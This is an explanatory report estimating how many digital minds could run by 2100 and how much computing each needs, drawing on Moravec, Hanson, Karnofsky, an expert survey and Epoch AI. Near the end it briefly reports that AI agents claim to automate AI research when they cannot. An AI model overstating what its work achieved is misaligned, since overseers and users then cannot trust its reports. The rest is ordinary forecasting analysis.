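# Trillions of Digital Minds Doing Science and Engineering by 2100: Scenarios and Computing Requirements

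## What does it mean to count digital minds, and how is their computing measured?

A digital mind is a software system that can do the thinking work of a person. The world today has the equivalent of about 12 million full-time human researchers. Some forecasters expect far more digital minds than that, perhaps a trillion or more by 2100, doing most of the world's science and engineering. How plausible that is depends a good deal on how much computing one mind needs and how much the world will have. It also depends on what "a trillion minds" means, because the phrase can refer to different amounts of work.

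Digital minds could be AI agents or whole-brain emulations. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task over many steps, using tools such as code and web search. Agents already exist, though human researchers can still do many things that agents can't. A whole-brain emulation ("emulation" for short) is a computer model of a particular brain, detailed enough to reproduce its behavior. Nobody has built one of a human brain. An agent gets its skills from training on text and practice problems, whereas an emulation would start with whatever the person knew at the time of the scan. This difference matters little for counting, because both are programs that need a certain amount of arithmetic per second to run, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run another copy.

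Minds of either kind would use scientific simulations as tools, for example to model air flowing over a wing or a drug molecule docking with a protein. These simulations aren't minds, so they don't count toward the population, but they take up computers that could otherwise run minds.

### FLOP/s and H100-equivalents

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, such as an addition or a multiplication. An amount of computing is measured in FLOP, and a machine's speed is measured in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it does each second.

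Because figures in FLOP/s are so large, analysts often count in chips instead. One H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, an AI chip that Nvidia released in 2022. An H100 performs about 10^15 (a thousand trillion) FLOP/s at 16-bit precision, where each number is stored in sixteen binary digits. In January 2026, *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks trends in AI, put the total capacity of the AI chips in Epoch's sales records at more than 15 million H100-equivalents. Epoch compares chips by their peak rate of 8-bit operations. Most recent AI chips, including the H100, do 8-bit arithmetic about twice as fast as 16-bit, so a chip's capacity in H100-equivalents is about the same at either precision. Converting that capacity back to FLOP/s does require knowing the precision, because the 8-bit figure is about twice the 16-bit one.

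Specification sheets list a chip's peak rate, but chips in use run well below it. Utilization is the fraction of the peak that a chip achieves, and memory is the main cause of low utilization. To produce each piece of text, a chip has to fetch the model's numbers from its high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory packaged with the chip, and its arithmetic units often sit idle until the numbers arrive. Epoch AI uses the total memory bandwidth of the world's AI chips as a rough proxy for the capacity to serve AI models. It found that this bandwidth has grown 4.1-fold a year, to 70 million terabytes per second for chips shipped since 2022.

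FLOP/s is therefore a convenient but flawed unit. In November 2026 Epoch AI published an Inference Performance Index, which rates chips on arithmetic, memory and communication between chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, the world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year on this index, while its 8-bit computing capacity grew only 2.6-fold. A forecaster who tracked only FLOP/s and assumed constant utilization would have missed more than half of the increase in the number of agents the chips could run.

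### One model, many instances

A company trains a model by running text and practice problems through a network of numbers, called parameters, and repeatedly adjusting them until the network does well. Inference is running the finished model. The model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word. Each token takes roughly two FLOP per active parameter (one used in producing that token), so a model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 200 billion FLOP per token.

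Training a model is an enormous one-off expense that produces a file of parameters. The company can copy that file onto as many chips as it owns. It can also run many copies of the model on the same chips at once through batching, in which the chips fetch the parameters from memory once and apply them to dozens or hundreds of users' requests together. Each running copy is called an instance, and a single trained model can run as millions of instances. They all share the same parameters, and each keeps only its own record of the text it has read and written.

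Batching, or serving many clients at once, gets the most tokens per second from a chip, according to Tom's Hardware's coverage of InferenceMax, a benchmark for AI servers. Each client then waits longer for an answer. An operator who wants very fast instances must run fewer of them together and gets less total work from the hardware.

This sharing makes it hard to say where one mind ends and the next begins. The philosopher Derek Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, notes that clusters of chips interweave the computations behind many different chat responses, so no conversation has its own separate piece of hardware. One conversation can also spread over several chips, or move between servers from one message to the next. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) considers candidates for the individual proposed by the philosopher David Chalmers: the model,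 a particular machine running it, a "virtual instance" that persists as the hardware under it changes, or the thread of a conversation, even if a different model takes over partway. It favors virtual instances. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which is about legal liability, describes a hypothetical agent that spawns seventeen instances of itself to work on one problem, and asks whether this makes one agent or seventeen. It looks for coherent bundles of beliefs and desires, which could give either answer depending on how the seventeen behave.

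Philosophers may one day settle whether the seventeen are one agent or many. The answer doesn't change how much work they do, so we can estimate a data center's research capacity without it. A population of digital researchers is then a bit like horsepower. It states a capacity in familiar units and doesn't imply that there are that many separate minds.

### Three ways to count

Forecasts of digital populations often slide between three numbers:

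- Instances running at one moment. This is the nearest thing to a head count.
- Human-equivalent researchers. One human-equivalent researcher is the amount of digital work that matches one full-time human researcher, on tasks that the system can do.
- Researcher-years, the work that accumulates over time. One human-equivalent researcher contributes one of these each year.

Suppose a company runs a million AI instances around the clock, each as skilled as a human researcher but ten times as fast. A week has 168 hours, so each instance works 4.2 times as long as a person with a 40-hour week. At ten times the speed, it does the work of 42 people, so the million instances do the work of 42 million.

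| | A million people on 40-hour weeks | A million instances at ten times human speed, around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Number at one moment | 1 million | 1 million |
| Human-equivalent researchers | 1 million | 42 million |
| Researcher-years after one year | 1 million | 42 million |
| Researcher-years after ten years | 10 million | 420 million |

Holidays would widen the gap a little. The gap might be narrower for emulations, because a copy of a human brain faithful enough to behave like the original might also get tired and want weekends off.

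The table also doesn't distinguish between one fast worker and many slower ones. One of these instances does a year of a person's work in under nine days, so it counts as 42 human-equivalents. But 42 people sharing that work may take longer if each step has to wait for the one before.

No one knows in advance how an AI instance's skill and speed will compare with a human's, so analysts need a rate for converting machine output into human work. The choice of rate can affect the count of digital minds more than the number of chips does. Epoch AI tried several rates on the hardware that OpenAI was using for inference in late 2025. It estimated that this hardware performed about 10^25 FLOP a day, enough for GPT-5, OpenAI's main model at the time, to produce about 19 trillion tokens.

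One rate goes by the speed of thought. People think at around 380 words a minute, which over an eight-hour day comes to about 240,000 tokens, and dividing by that gives 80 million digital workers. Another goes by finished tasks. On software problems from METR, an organization that measures how long a task AI systems can complete, GPT-5 used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens for what takes a person an hour. That works out to between 2.4 million and 24 million workers. Epoch blended the two into a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. Then there is the older habit of dividing total computing by an estimate for the human brain. At 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, the same hardware amounts to only about 100,000 workers. (Epoch's post calls this around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but the figures it prints give a ratio of about 70.)

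The same set of chips could therefore count as either 100,000 workers or 80 million, depending on the rate used. The rate based on finished tasks seems the best of these for counting researchers, because it compares the work that AI and people complete. It still somewhat overstates the number of digital workers, because Epoch's comparison covers tasks that the AI can already do, and a software task with a clear end is much better defined than most research.

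### The population formula

Given a figure for one mind, the number that can run at one moment follows from a single formula:

> population = (total FLOP/s × share given to minds × utilization) ÷ (FLOP/s per mind at human speed × speed multiple)

Total FLOP/s is the combined peak capacity of all the chips being counted. The share given to minds is what remains after training, experiments, scientific simulations and other uses of computers. This share can be well below one. Epoch AI estimated that about 44% of OpenAI's computing went to inference, and most of that presumably served ordinary chatbot users rather than research. AI developers rent much of their capacity, so Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* distinguishes between owning chips and using them. For inference, Epoch assumed utilization between 5% and 30%.

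In the denominator, FLOP/s per mind at human speed is the computing needed to keep one mind working at a person's pace. For an agent, it is the FLOP per token times the tokens per second the work requires. For an emulation, it comes from an estimate of the arithmetic needed to model a brain. The speed multiple is how many times faster than a person the mind runs.

Suppose a company has a million H100-equivalents, or 10^21 FLOP/s. It gives half of this to digital researchers and achieves 20% utilization, which leaves 10^20 FLOP/s of useful work. If one mind at human speed needs 10^14 FLOP/s, the company can run a million minds at human speed, or 100,000 at ten times that speed. The figure of 10^14 was chosen only because it divides easily, and published estimates range from well below it to well above it.

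Working around the clock, each population does the work of 4.2 million human researchers. Speed doesn't change the total, because the same chips can run only a tenth as many minds at ten times the speed. A given stock of chips does a fixed amount of work, which its owner can divide among more or fewer minds. A forecast of a trillion minds is therefore almost no guide to the computing required unless it includes their speed. A trillion instances running around the clock at human speed would do the work of 4.2 trillion people working 40-hour weeks. Matching one trillion such people would take about 240 billion instances at human speed, or 24 billion at ten times human speed.

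The formula treats utilization as independent of speed, so it underestimates the computing that fast minds need. Utilization falls as the speed multiple rises, because faster instances share each read from memory with fewer others in a batch. Running a mind ten times as fast probably takes more than ten times the computing.

### A trillion against the human research workforce

The latest global figure from the UNESCO Institute for Statistics is 1,486 full-time-equivalent researchers per million inhabitants in 2023, up from 1,141 in 2015 (UN Statistics Division, 2026, *The Sustainable Development Goals Extended Report 2026*). Multiplying that by the 2024 world population of 8.2 billion (United Nations, 2024) gives about 12 million researchers. UNESCO's earlier total was 8.8 million for 2018 (Science|Business, 2021). At 4.4% a year, the average growth since 2015, that total would have reached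 only about 11 million by 2023, so some of the rise probably reflects revised data.

"Full-time equivalent" here means the hours people spend on research and development, divided by the hours in a standard full-time job. A professor who spends half her time on research counts as half a researcher. According to Our World in Data, the tally includes master's and doctoral students who do research, and it covers the social sciences, humanities and arts as well as science and engineering. The number of scientists and engineers alone is therefore somewhat lower.

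A trillion digital minds would be about 80,000 times as many as the 12 million human researchers. If the trillion were instances running nonstop at human speed, they would work about 340,000 times as many hours. Growth in the human workforce would not close this gap. At 4.4% a year, the number of researchers would reach roughly 330 million by 2100, or about one in thirty of the 10.2 billion people the United Nations projects for that year. Even if all 10.2 billion became researchers, a trillion would still be about 100 times as many.

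### Consciousness

This arithmetic doesn't settle whether a digital mind has experiences, which is how some of the literature defines the term. In *Futures with Digital Minds*, a survey of experts, Caviola and Saad (2025) defined a digital mind as any computer system with a capacity for subjective experience. By that definition, whether a program counts depends on whether it can feel, not on how well it does chemistry. They considered giving the experts a rule for telling one mind from the next, but struggled to find a suitable one. They asked about the size of the population in terms of its total capacity for welfare, expressed as an equivalent number of humans.

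Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, instead counts systems that show enough of five observable traits, including stable goals, a coherent personality and general intelligence. He leaves open whether these systems feel anything. He scores each trait from 1 to 3 and squares the total, so a system scoring 10 counts as about twice as "minded" as one scoring 7. He also distinguishes between the number of individuals, the cognitive work they do, their welfare and their effect on society, and warns that these can diverge.

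In the example of the company with a million chips, a million minds at human speed do the same amount of research as 100,000 minds at ten times that speed. If the minds were conscious, the larger group might matter more morally, but the population formula doesn't account for this.

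## Who has forecast digital populations this large, and on what reasoning?

Forecasts of enormous digital populations go back at least to the early 1990s. Some are based on how many minds the available matter could hold, and others on how an economy would change once its workers could be copied. Few give a date, and most include little detail about what the minds would do.

### How many minds would fit

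The roboticist Hans Moravec spent decades estimating how fast a computer would have to be to match a human brain. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* he recalled an early figure of about 10^12 operations per second, which he wrote up in 1974 and based on a comparison of the switching operations in a brain with those in computer circuits. He had raised the estimate to 10^13 by 1988, and he raised it to 10^14 ten years later in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (Moravec, 1998).

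Moravec's 1998 figure starts from the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye, because robot-vision programs do a similar job. The retina detects edges and motion at about a million points, ten times a second. A program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes about 10^9 instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, so matching all of it would take about 10^14. Moravec predicted that cheap machines would reach this speed in the 2020s. This was a pretty good hardware forecast: an H100 does about 10^15 operations a second, though it isn't cheap. But the method assumes that the rest of the brain does about as much computing for its size as the retina does. A fast enough computer would also still need the right program.

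Moravec (1992), in *Pigs in Cyberspace*, had already made a much larger estimate, of how many minds a solar system could store. He allowed 10^15 bits for a brain and a thousand times more for a simulated body and its surroundings, or 10^18 bits per inhabitant. The solar system has about 10^56 atoms. If every 100 atoms stored one bit, they could hold 10^36 inhabitants, or 10^30 cities of a million each. At the same density, a trillion inhabitants would fit into less than 5,000 tonnes of silicon.

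These minds are only in storage, and Moravec didn't give a date or work out what it would take to run them all. He imagined an economy in which programs sell their work for memory and computing time, and those that earn too little shrink and disappear. Some programs solve physics and engineering problems that lead to better computers.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar estimate for processing power in *Are You Living in a Computer Simulation?* (2003). He estimated that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform roughly 10^42 operations per second, and that a brain performs between 10^14 and 10^17. Dividing the first figure by the second gives at least 10^25 minds at human speed. Bostrom was considering whether we might be living in a simulation, and he didn't predict that anyone would build such a computer by a particular year.

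Even Bostrom's lower figure is ten trillion times larger than a trillion. If estimates like these are even roughly right, the laws of physics allow far more than a trillion minds. We can't tell from such estimates whether anyone would make that many, let alone by 2100.

### Why copies would multiply

In *If Uploads Come First*, Robin Hanson (1994), an economist at George Mason University who had earlier worked in AI research, gave a reason to expect digital minds even if designing an intelligent program from scratch turns out to be extremely hard. Scientists might learn to model synapses and other small parts of the brain well enough to build an emulation, which he called an upload, without understanding how the whole brain thinks.

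His example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer. Someone offers to pay for a copy of her. She doesn't care whether there are more people like her, so she asks only whether the copy would find its life worth living. If a lawyer's wages cover a tolerable life, she agrees. If wages are higher than that, the copy could borrow the price of its hardware and repay the loan from its earnings. The same reasoning applies to each further copy until wages have fallen to the lowest level she would accept.

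A few lawyers willing to be copied could supply as many copies as anyone will hire, though Hanson wanted enough of them that they couldn't conspire to keep wages up. Many other lawyers would lose their jobs even as the total number of lawyers rose, and a large fraction of that total would be copies of one person.

Hanson accepted that most people probably wouldn't want to make thousands of copies of themselves who would live in poverty, but he thought this would matter less and less. Uploads who liked copying themselves would multiply until those who refused were a tiny share of the population. He didn't expect the uploads who liked copying to end up as poor as possible, because an upload who made copies recklessly would lose out in the long run to one whose copies earned a good return.

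In 1994, Hanson suggested that billions of copies of the first few dozen uploads might fill almost all jobs, and that billions could live in one high-rise building, in bodies about 7 millimeters tall. His late-2000s essay in IEEE Spectrum, *Economics Of The Singularity*, contains an early forecast in the trillions. He expected investors to pay for copies of whichever people made the most flexible, cooperative and productive workers. If docile minds proved the most productive, he wrote, the population might consist mainly of "trillions of copies each of a few very docile human minds." This forecast assumes that emulation works and is cheap, that docile minds are the most productive, and that governments fail to restrict copying. Hanson thought they would fail because the profits would create a black market.

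His case for rapid growth comes from economic history. By his figures, the number of hunter-gatherers doubled about every 250,000 years and the farming population about every 900 years, while the industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. Growth therefore sped up roughly 250-fold at one transition and 60-fold at the next. Another jump of that size, he wrote, would bring the doubling time down to between a week and a month. (Dividing 15 years by 250 and by 60 actually gives about three weeks and three months.)

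In the same essay, Hanson also estimated when the next transition would come. By his count, animal brains doubled in size 16 times before humans appeared, and the industrial economy had so far doubled about 10 times. He expected the next transition by around 2075 if the industrial era lasts for as many doublings as the era of brain growth did. Six more doublings at 15 years each would take 90 years, which would put the transition closer to 2100. A pattern drawn from so few transitions could easily be a coincidence.

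### *The Age of Em*

Hanson (2016), in *The Age of Em*, expanded the argument into a book about a society of emulations, or "ems." He assumed that ems are cheap to make and that they compete in lightly regulated markets. He also assumed that other kinds of AI are less than halfway to human abilities when ems arrive, so that there is plenty of work for ems to do. The population then grows like this:

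1. Companies scan some very able people. Each em can do its original's job, and a copy of a trained em needs no further training.
2. Ems, or their investors, make another copy wherever a job pays more than the hardware costs.
3. The copies compete for work and wages fall. By the time there are ems of 1,000 different people, and 1,000 useful tweaks to their minds, almost all wages are within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities.
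4. Computers keep getting cheaper, which makes further copies worthwhile. The number of ems therefore grows faster than the economy does.
5. Factories can turn out workers as quickly as they turn out machines, so growth no longer has to wait for children to grow up.

Suppose the hardware for one em rents for $1 an hour and accountants earn $50. Anyone who runs a copy of a good accountant makes $49 an hour, so people keep adding copies, and each one pushes the wage down slightly. They stop when the wage reaches perhaps $4 or less. If the hardware rent then drops to 10 cents an hour, more copies become profitable and the population starts growing again.

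Hanson estimated that the em economy would double every few weeks. He based this partly on how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in goods and partly on the historical pattern of growth rates. He expected the era to last about two years before something else replaced it. An economy that doubled monthly for that long would become about 17 million times larger. The typical em would run at 1,000 times human speed and experience the two years as 2,000 years.

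The number of ems needed to do a given amount of work depends heavily on their speed. In Hanson's scenario, ems work perhaps 12 hours of each subjective day. At 1,000 times human speed, with no days off, one em does the work of about 2,100 people on 40-hour weeks, so fewer than 500 million would match a trillion human workers. A trillion ems at that speed would need a thousand times as much computing as a trillion at human speed, because Hanson took the cost of an em to be roughly proportional to its speed.

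In his summary of the book, he describes the next era as having "groups of size trillion," larger than those of earlier eras. Reason's *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, a review of the book, describes competing clans, each made up of possibly billions or even trillions of copies of one person. A thousand clans of a trillion members each would total 10^15 ems.

The copying argument implies that the population stops growing when wages are close to the cost of hardware. To get a head count from that, we would also need to know how much work employers want done at such a low wage, and how many computers exist to do it. The summary's figure of a trillion comes instead from extrapolating group sizes from the forager, farmer and industrial eras. Hanson's reasons for expecting a great many ems are therefore much stronger than his reasons for expecting a trillion.

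### What reviewers objected to

Scott Alexander objected in *Book Review* (Slate Star Codex, 2016) that Hanson overstates how well people can forecast the distant future, since most of Hanson's examples of successful forecasting looked only 10 to 30 years ahead. Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist at George Mason, was willing to grant that emulation would work, but complained on Econlib that "the reasoning simply isn't very rigorous" and that Hanson only pretends to avoid the philosophy of mind.

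Hanson had met some of these complaints in comments on his drafts, and he answered them in the book. He argued that past forecasters had foreseen, at least dimly, how disruptive technologies would change society. His method is to assume one new technology and apply standard results from economics, physics and other fields. Other readers found the em world repellent or asked why they should care about it. Hanson asked them to try to see it as its residents would before disowning it.

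Alexander's objection seems more damaging to a forecast about 2100, especially where Hanson gives precise figures. Caplan's point about the philosophy of mind matters less here because an em that can do a lawyer's work would push down lawyers' wages whether or not it feels anything.

Hanson's answer on regulation is weaker. He agreed that strong global coordination could stop mass copying, but thought the surveillance this required would be hard to manage. That is plausible for a few thousand illicit copies in a basement, but a trillion minds would need so many computers and so much electricity that they would be much harder to hide.

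Hanson's forecast also depends on the order in which the technologies arrive. The reviewer at the blog Bayesian Investor was most uncertain about his assumptions on human-level AI. That doubt now looks justified, because AI agents already do some skilled work and nobody has emulated a human brain. If agents learn to do the remaining jobs at a lower cost, there may never be much demand for ems.

### Copying without emulation

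The digital population could still be large without ems. Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made the relevant argument in a 2021 Cold Takes post, *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal*. By a digital person he mainly meant a simulation of a particular human in a virtual environment. *The Age of Em* inspired much of the post, although Karnofsky found the book too specific in many places and didn't expect a world of digital people to look much like the one it describes.

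Karnofsky expected digital people to bring extraordinary economic growth, because anyone could copy them and run them faster than humans. He thought they could also spread through the galaxy, since they could live wherever computers can run. Both conclusions also apply to AI agents that don't emulate human brains, because their owners could copy them, speed them up or send them to data centers in space.

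Karnofsky's hopes for social science depend on something close to emulation. A digital person could make two copies of herself and have only one of them meditate for several years. Comparing the copies would be a far better controlled experiment than psychologists can run now, but it would tell us about people only if the copies reacted as people do. Karnofsky also discussed how much power someone would have over a digital person by controlling her virtual world, such as the power to abolish pain or inflict it. That concern applies only if the digital person can have experiences, as an emulation might but an agent might not.

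Karnofsky also worried about "lock-in," meaning a government or ideology that stays in power more or less forever. Digital people needn't age or die, and whoever runs their environment could program it to reset whenever the wrong group seemed about to take over. This requires people, or something like them, to live inside software, but they needn't be scans of anyone's brain. Karnofsky wrote that similar consequences would follow from any technology that could duplicate human minds and give extreme control over their experiences.

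For science and engineering, then, the argument depends mainly on copying. This helps the forecast of a trillion, which no longer requires brain scanning. It also introduces a new weakness, because an agent may lack abilities that an emulation would get from the person scanned. If an agent can't run a physical experiment, making a trillion copies of it wouldn't add that ability. Karnofsky gave no number, though he expected that the population could become "staggeringly large."

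### What experts expected in 2025

Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad asked explicitly about a trillion in their survey, *Futures with Digital Minds*, which 67 people answered in February and March 2025. By main expertise, 18 were digital-minds researchers, 18 were specialists in AI research and policy, 7 were professional forecasters, and 20 were philosophers, cognitive scientists or other academics. The other four claimed no specific expertise. The survey defined digital minds as conscious and as having a capacity for welfare at least roughly equal to a typical human's.

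The median participant gave a 90% probability that such minds are possible in principle. The median probability that someone will have created one was 20% by 2030, 40% by 2040, 50% by 2050 and 65% by 2100. Caviola and Saad then asked how many years after the first digital mind all digital minds together would match the welfare capacity of various numbers of humans.

| Combined welfare capacity equal to | Median answer, in years | Mean answer, leaving out "never" |
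|---|---|---|
| 1,000 humans | 1 | 12.9 |
| 1 million humans | 2 | 33.2 |
| 1 billion humans | 5 | 89.2 |
| 1 trillion humans | 10 | 497.6 |

The means are much higher than the medians because a few participants expected growth to take hundreds or thousands of years, a disagreement the medians don't reflect.

The estimate of ten years to reach a trillion is conditional, because participants had to assume that the first digital mind would be a machine-learning system and would exist by 2040. One of them pointed out that digital minds are presumably easy to make in such a world, so more would soon follow. The median probability of any digital mind by 2040 was only 40%. Crudely combining that with an even chance of reaching a trillion within the next ten years gives about 20% by 2050. The survey didn't ask for an unconditional probability by 2100.

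Caviola and Saad defined welfare capacity as a mind's capacity to be benefited or harmed in a way that matters morally in itself, so total welfare capacity can also differ from the number of minds. A mind that has many more experiences per hour than a person might have a larger capacity. A billion minds, each with a thousand times the human capacity, would count as a trillion humans. Most participants doubted that such minds would account for much of the total in the first ten years, so their forecasts of welfare capacity may have been fairly close to the number of digital minds they expected.

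In their comments, participants gave several reasons related to computing for expecting such fast growth. One was that a company with enough computing to train one digital mind could probably run thousands or millions soon afterwards. Another was that the world might well have 10^27 FLOP/s of "effective" computing when the first digital mind appears, enough to run a trillion minds at 10^15 FLOP/s each. Effective computing counts better algorithms as though they were extra chips. In actual chips, 10^27 FLOP/s is about 67,000 times the capacity of the 15 million H100-equivalents in Epoch AI's records, so the argument depends heavily on growth in both hardware and software.

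Others doubted that people would want so many conscious machines, or that governments would allow them. One participant imagined that developers would rapidly create a million digital minds without thinking much about it, and described three things that might happen next. Society might realize what it had done and stop, in which case a billion could be hundreds of years away. The minds might want to reproduce and pass a billion within a couple of years. Or a catastrophe might wipe out the computers along with everything else. Some participants called the question about a trillion especially speculative, and one thought a population that large deserved a lower probability just because it seemed so much like science fiction.

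Caviola and Saad warn that their survey probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important. They found participants through digital-minds research groups, academic networks, AI organizations and their own contacts, and approached people who had published on AI consciousness or welfare. The bias may be small on timing, since they cite a larger and more representative survey of AI researchers that also estimated a 50% chance of AI with subjective experience by 2050. But there is no such check on the question about a trillion, where enthusiasm for the subject could shorten the estimates most.

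### How many of them would be researchers?

None of these is a forecast of a trillion researchers. Moravec mentioned physics and engineering alongside chess, art and business. Karnofsky's digital people do most of what humans do. In the survey, the median participant expected only about 10% of digital minds to have a social role, such as talking with people, and the rest could do anything else. Hanson's ems work in every occupation. He thought innovation would still matter greatly to their economy, but less than it does to ours, because more of its growth would come from adding workers and machines.

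If one in 700 digital minds did research, about the same share as in the human population, a trillion digital minds would include around 1.5 billion researchers, more than 100 times the number of human researchers today. A trillion digital researchers at that share would require a digital population of about 700 trillion. The share might well be higher among digital minds, since almost all of them would be working adults and the owners of the computers could assign far more of them to research. Some forecasters estimate the number of digital researchers directly, from how many copies of a model its developer could run on the chips that trained it.

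## How much computing does one AI researcher use?

How many copies of a model a set of chips can run depends on how much computing each copy uses. The usual starting point is two FLOP per active parameter for each token. This is a reasonable guide to the arithmetic, but chips running AI agents often reach their memory limits first.

### Reading, writing and remembering

A model can read much faster than it can write. All the text in a request is available from the start, so the chips can process thousands of tokens together. The model has to write one token at a time, because each token depends on the ones before it. For every new token, the chips have to fetch the model's parameters from memory again.

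Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives figures for Kimi K2.6, an open model with a trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. The parameters take up 500 gigabytes, and a rack of 72 Nvidia GB200 chips needs about 0.87 milliseconds to fetch them from memory. In that time, the rack could do the arithmetic for almost 10,000 tokens, at two FLOP per active parameter for each token. But each fetch yields only one new token per user, so a rack generating text for a few dozen users leaves most of its arithmetic units idle.

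Users in the same batch share each fetch of the parameters, but each user also needs some memory of their own. As the model reads, it saves intermediate results for each token, called the KV cache, so that it doesn't have to recalculate them. With 8,500 tokens of context, Kimi K2.6's cache is about 280 megabytes per user, and the chips have to fetch all of it for every token the model writes for that user.

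Agents need far more than this, because they build up long records of files, test results and their own earlier reasoning. Epoch's Inference Performance Index assumes that each agent has 262,000 tokens already in its cache and processes about 1,000 new ones per request, according to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), a Russian news report. At Kimi K2.6's rate, that much context takes about 8.6 gigabytes. Once the parameters were loaded, the rack could hold about 1,500 such agents, or 21 per chip. Kimi K2.6 compresses its cache, so the rack would hold fewer agents if they ran on a model that didn't.

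Those 1,500 agents would also be fairly slow. The rack has to read its entire memory once for each token an agent generates, which takes about 23 milliseconds and limits each agent to 43 tokens per second. Epoch found that real systems reach only about 30% of their peak memory bandwidth, which would lower the limit to 13. Operators can recover some speed with speculative decoding, in which a small model predicts the next few tokens and the main model checks them together.

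Newer chips have improved more at serving agents than at arithmetic, mainly because of their memory. On Epoch's index, one GB300 (a 2025 Nvidia chip) can serve eight times as many agent requests as the older H200, a much bigger advantage than it has in peak 8-bit arithmetic. But the index measures potential, and when Epoch checked it against a newer model, Kimi K3, the GB300 reached about half the predicted throughput. Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, start their count of future agents from projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory.

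An agent's token count can be a misleading measure of its computing because it has already read most of its input. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, more than 85% of agents' tokens come from cached prompts, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*. A call-center consultancy found that 96% of the input to its own AI agents was earlier conversation. Cached tokens need little new arithmetic but still occupy memory.

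Prices roughly follow these differences. In 2026, OpenAI charged $5 per million tokens for new text that GPT-5.6 Sol read, 50 cents for cached text and $30 for text it wrote, according to *Announcing a major Price drop for 5.6 Terra and Luna*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum.

### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

In *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) reached Epoch's figure of 7 million digital workers by first estimating how many tokens GPT-5 could produce in a day. They inferred from news reports that OpenAI had about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used around 480,000 of them for inference. After allowing for low utilization, they estimated that those chips produced about 10^25 useful FLOP a day. That is roughly 12% of the peak 8-bit output of 480,000 H100s.

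OpenAI hasn't published the size of GPT-5. Denain and colleagues guessed that it has 50 billion to 300 billion active parameters, which would mean each token takes 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP. Dividing 10^25 FLOP a day by these figures gives 17 trillion to 100 trillion tokens a day.

They also estimated the total from ChatGPT's traffic. About 4 billion messages a day, at an assumed 4,000 tokens each, comes to 16 trillion tokens. Adding a quarter for software developers who use the model directly makes 20 trillion. Combining the two methods gave a median of 19 trillion. As a check, they noted that Google's models were processing around 35 trillion tokens a day, but that figure probably includes text that the models read, which makes it weaker support for the estimate.

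The table shows the computing per worker implied by each way of converting tokens into workers. The last column is a worker's share of the 10^25 FLOP divided by the number of seconds in an eight-hour day.

| Conversion | Tokens per workday | Workers | FLOP/s per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed of human thought | 240,000 | 80 million | 4×10^12 |
| Finished software tasks | 800,000 to 8 million | 2.4 million to 24 million | 1.4×10^13 to 1.4×10^14 |
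| Epoch's blended median | | 7 million | 5×10^13 |

A digital worker uses about 5×10^13 FLOP/s, and one H100-equivalent does the daily work of about 15 people. Epoch's 90% interval of 400,000 to around 300 million workers corresponds to a range from about 9×10^14 down to 10^12 FLOP/s per worker. These figures count arithmetic the chips actually perform, so using them in the population formula also requires applying utilization. Because the chips can run all day, OpenAI's hardware could run about 2.3 million workers at a time, in three eight-hour shifts, at 5×10^13 FLOP/s each.

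Thinking speed is an unreliable basis for counting workers. The *Compute Forecast* behind AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, projects that a leading company will run about a million superintelligent copies at the end of 2027, each thinking at 500 words per second, or 50 times human speed. This implies that people think at 600 words per minute, more than 1.5 times the 380 that Epoch assumes. A model may also need many more words than a person to reach the same result.

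An agent that writes quickly may still take hours to finish a task. Epoch suggests that users will accept speeds down to roughly 35 tokens per second. At that rate, the 100,000 to 1 million tokens that GPT-5 used on a one-hour software task would take between 48 minutes and eight hours.

The brain-based method, at 10^15 FLOP/s per brain, gave only about 100,000 workers, roughly one-seventieth of 7 million. Epoch AI reports a 500-fold gap, which may be left over from an earlier draft. The article's abstract mentions "tens of millions" of workers, and 50 million would be 500 times 100,000.

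The comparison also assumes that the brains work 24 hours a day and the people they replace work eight. If each brain worked an eight-hour shift, the same hardware would supply about 350,000 a day, just below the bottom of Epoch's 90% interval, and the gap would shrink to 20-fold.

### What the estimate leaves out

The 7 million workers can do only the tasks that AI can already do. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Publications* page listed a test of six models, including Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on real tasks from Epoch's own work. None met Epoch's standard for its employees. Since Epoch is a research organization, this is some evidence that a full digital researcher didn't yet exist at any price.

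Failed attempts also use computing. If an agent succeeds half the time and its failures are easy to spot, each success uses twice as much computing as a single attempt, on average. Long projects can waste much more if nobody checks the work until the end. An agent with an even chance of getting through each hour without a serious mistake would complete an eight-hour project only once in 256 attempts, on average. If someone checked the work every hour and the agent repeated only the hours that went wrong, the project would take an average of 16 hours of work.

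The amount of computing a digital researcher needs therefore depends a lot on how easy the research is to check. A programmer can run a test in seconds, but an error in the design of an experiment might not show up for months. The agent's own report may not help much. In an October 2026 article, David Owen and Lynette Bye of Epoch AI answered "Not yet, but it will claim otherwise" to the question of whether AI can automate AI research.

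Harder problems also take more thought. The talk *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence* explains that reasoning models, which write out long chains of intermediate steps before answering, get more accurate on many tasks as users spend more on running them. A software task that takes a person an hour is therefore a poor guide to how long a model should think about an unsolved problem in chemistry.

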